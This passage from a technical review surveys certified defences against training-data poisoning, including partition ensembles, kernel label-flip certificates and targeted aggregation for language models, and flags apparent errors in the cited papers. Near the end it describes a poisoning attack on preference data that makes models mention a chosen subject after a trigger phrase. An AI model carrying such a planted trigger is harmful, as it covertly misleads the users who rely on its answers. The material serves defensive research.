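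The conjecture also implies that any defence clearly stronger than DPA must contain a more data-efficient learner. Certified nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by the training images most similar to it, tolerate far more poison than DPA when low accuracy is acceptable. When Wang and colleagues replaced DPA's base learner with a nearest-neighbour rule that used the same image features as these classifiers, DPA became about as robust as they were. The advantage came from the features and the learner rather than from a better way of combining votes.

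### Voters with different prices

Both refinements keep the worst-case assumption that a single change to a model's training set can change its vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead use the smallest number of changes that can change each model's vote. In their regression ensembles, each vote is either within a limit or above it. If the shards are disjoint, the attacker's best plan is to start with the votes that take the fewest changes to flip. The certified radius is therefore one less than the minimum total number of changes needed to overturn the result.

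Suppose five models vote and four of them are within the limit, with votes that take 3, 4, 5 and 6 changes to the training data to flip. The attacker has to flip two of these four votes, which takes at least 3 + 4 = 7 changes, so the radius is 6. Under the worst-case voter assumption, it would be 1.

It is hard to determine how many changes to a model's training set are needed to change its vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd know of no efficient method for models in general, so they retrain each model once for every example in its training set, leaving that example out. If all the resulting models vote the same way, no single deletion can change the vote, so at least two are needed. This works only against deletions, and proving that at least three are needed would mean retraining with every possible pair left out.

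If an attacker must make two changes to the training data to flip each vote, the radius slightly more than doubles, from r to 2r + 1. Doubling k could have a similar effect, but it would halve each model's training data. The retraining requires N + k models in total for disjoint shards, or 50,250 networks for CIFAR-10 with k = 250. At the training speed that Rezaei and colleagues measured, this would take about 600 hours, more than twelve times as long as finite aggregation with d = 16. Hammoudeh and Lowd's simpler base models train much faster.

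Combining weighting with overlap gave the largest certificates of the four ensemble methods on all six datasets, at the largest k tested. Weighting without overlap came second, ahead of overlap without weighting. The ranking somewhat favours weighting, because its certificates cover only deletions while the others also cover insertions. For house prices in Ames and for life expectancy, the combined method certified half of the test predictions against deletion of 1% of the training set, or about 26 examples.

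A single nearest-neighbour model trained on all the data certified fewer predictions than the ensembles, but those it certified could withstand much larger attacks. On the weather data, its largest certified radius was five times that of the best ensemble. Partitioning can therefore reduce robustness for learners that are already stable. Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate that splitting such a model's data among an ensemble would roughly halve its radius, because the attacker needs to corrupt only half of the voters and can ignore the rest of the data.

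### Exact prices for very wide networks

For attackers who can only flip training labels, Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate the fewest flips that would change a neural network's prediction, without retraining the network. They rely on a known equivalence between infinitely wide networks and kernel methods, which score a test image by a weighted sum of the training labels. In the versions they use, the weights don't depend on the labels. An attacker can therefore change a two-class prediction with the fewest flips by flipping the labels that support it, from the largest weight down, until the prediction changes. Counting these flips gives the exact minimum. With more classes, the minimum needed to get a vote for a particular class is hard to compute exactly, but upper and lower bounds almost coincided in their experiments.

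EnsembleCert, which covers whole ensembles, then finds the combination of vote changes that puts a rival class ahead of the winner with the least poisoning. The attacker has a few options for each model.

| Model's original vote | New vote | Votes by which the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| The winner | The rival | 2 |
| The winner | The cheapest other class | 1 |
| A third class | The rival | 1 |

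Choosing at most one option per model to close the gap with the least total poisoning is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, which standard dynamic programming solves quickly. The program doesn't need to check whether the rival also beats all the other classes. If another class finishes ahead of the rival, electing that class takes no more poisoning, so the minimum over all rivals already covers it.

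Suppose a rival class has to close a gap of three votes. It takes 30 flips to switch one of the winner's voters to the rival, 10 to switch a voter for a third class to the rival, and 12 to switch another of the winner's voters to some other class. If every other switch takes more than 40 flips, the smallest successful attack combines the first two and uses 40 flips. The prediction is therefore safe from this rival up to 39 flips, whereas counting votes alone would certify only one flip.

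On CIFAR-10, taking into account how many label flips each shard's vote can withstand certifies up to 26.5% more flips in the median with 10 shards than counting votes does with 1,000. On MNIST, the median correctly classified image withstood 356 flips with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. These results require strong regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a model from fitting individual labels too closely. With weak regularisation, a few flips can change even a large shard's vote. Accounting for those flips then improves little on vote counting, and the median number of certified flips on CIFAR-10 grows with the number of shards.

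With stable models, a single network may do better than any ensemble. One wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10 had some predictions certified against 1,000 label flips (2% of the training labels), while Levine and Feizi's label-flip ensembles had none certified beyond 500. In telling the digit 1 from 7, a single model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

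The method assumes that the attacker cannot insert, delete or alter images. The networks also use features that another model learned from the unlabelled images, so those images must be trustworthy. The main results describe infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested finite linear models, using a different, looser bound on how many labels an attacker must change to change each model's vote. This still certified substantially more than vote counting on CIFAR-10, but it was so slow that they tried only small numbers of shards.

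The EnsembleCert paper counts finite aggregation and run-off election among the state of the art for general poisoning, but it does not compare EnsembleCert with either. Its only partition-based baseline is the label-flip version of DPA.

A run-off certificate could in principle account for the number of flips needed to change each model's vote. In the final, the attacker's only useful change to a model that prefers the winner is to reverse that preference. For these wide networks, the method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues can already calculate exactly how many flips that takes, so certifying the final would only require sorting these numbers. The first round is harder because two rivals must both overtake the winner. Overlap is harder still because one flip can count towards changing several votes.

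### Certificates against one harmful output

A certificate can also cover larger attacks if it guarantees less. For generated text, Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, which means that no token changes, from validity, which means that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia. Replacing "You should" with "To" at the start of a reply breaks stability but may do no harm.

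Targeted partition aggregation uses disjoint shards and keeps the worst-case voter assumption. It counts how many votes must change before one chosen token wins. If the target has v votes, changing r votes can raise its count to at most v + r. Every other token must then end with at most v + r − 1 votes, so the attacker must remove any votes above that limit. The attack is possible only if r is at least the total number of these excess votes.

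For example, suppose 20 models give one token 9 votes, a second 8 and a third 3, while the harmful token has none and loses ties. A single change can make the second token win, so the stability radius is 0. Six changes can give the harmful token at most six votes, so to elect it the attacker would have to reduce both leaders to five, which means removing 4 + 3 = 7 votes. Seven changes are enough to elect it, so the validity radius is 6.

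The formula printed in the paper mistakenly gives the target's final number of votes instead of the number it has to gain, so it overstates the radius unless the target starts with no votes. If 500 models split 300 to 200 between the winner and the target, 51 changes are enough for the target to win, but the formula gives 250. It is unclear from the paper whether the program that produced its results has the same error.

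This doubt affects the largest reported certificate. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of a language model of about a billion parameters on each shard. The ensemble called the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning, and its median radius was 249. A radius of 249 requires a nearly unanimous vote, but the printed formula would give 250 whenever the votes are split between only the winning tool and the target. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses up to 5.9 times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

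They also tested the 20-shard ensembles trained on human preferences, using the first token of a helpful but potentially unsafe answer as the target. The table compares this narrow guarantee under plurality voting with the run-off's guarantee that the first token doesn't change at all.

| Model | Harmful token ruled out, 5 changes | Harmful token ruled out, 9 changes | Any change ruled out by run-off, 9 changes |
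|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 99.1% | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 98.5% | 26.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 95.6% | 38.6% | 53.9% |

At nine changes, the broader guarantee from run-off voting covers more prompts than the narrow guarantee from plurality voting. The run-off figures may be off by one, in which case the two guarantees cover about the same number of prompts at eight changes. A run-off certificate against a specific target might do better than either, but Ghitu and Wicker do not develop one.

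The reported figures are much higher, 93% to 99% at nine changes, for a collective certificate that limits the attacker to one poisoned dataset for a whole batch of prompts. However, the program as printed lets the attacker corrupt only models that already vote for the target, which is the opposite of what the proof describes, so these figures need checking against a corrected program.

Ghitu and Wicker also ran a practical attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than any 20-shard certificate covers. The attack trained models to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after a trigger phrase. In the worst case, its success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% against the ensemble. Voting may not explain the whole difference, because each model in the ensemble trained for only 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000.
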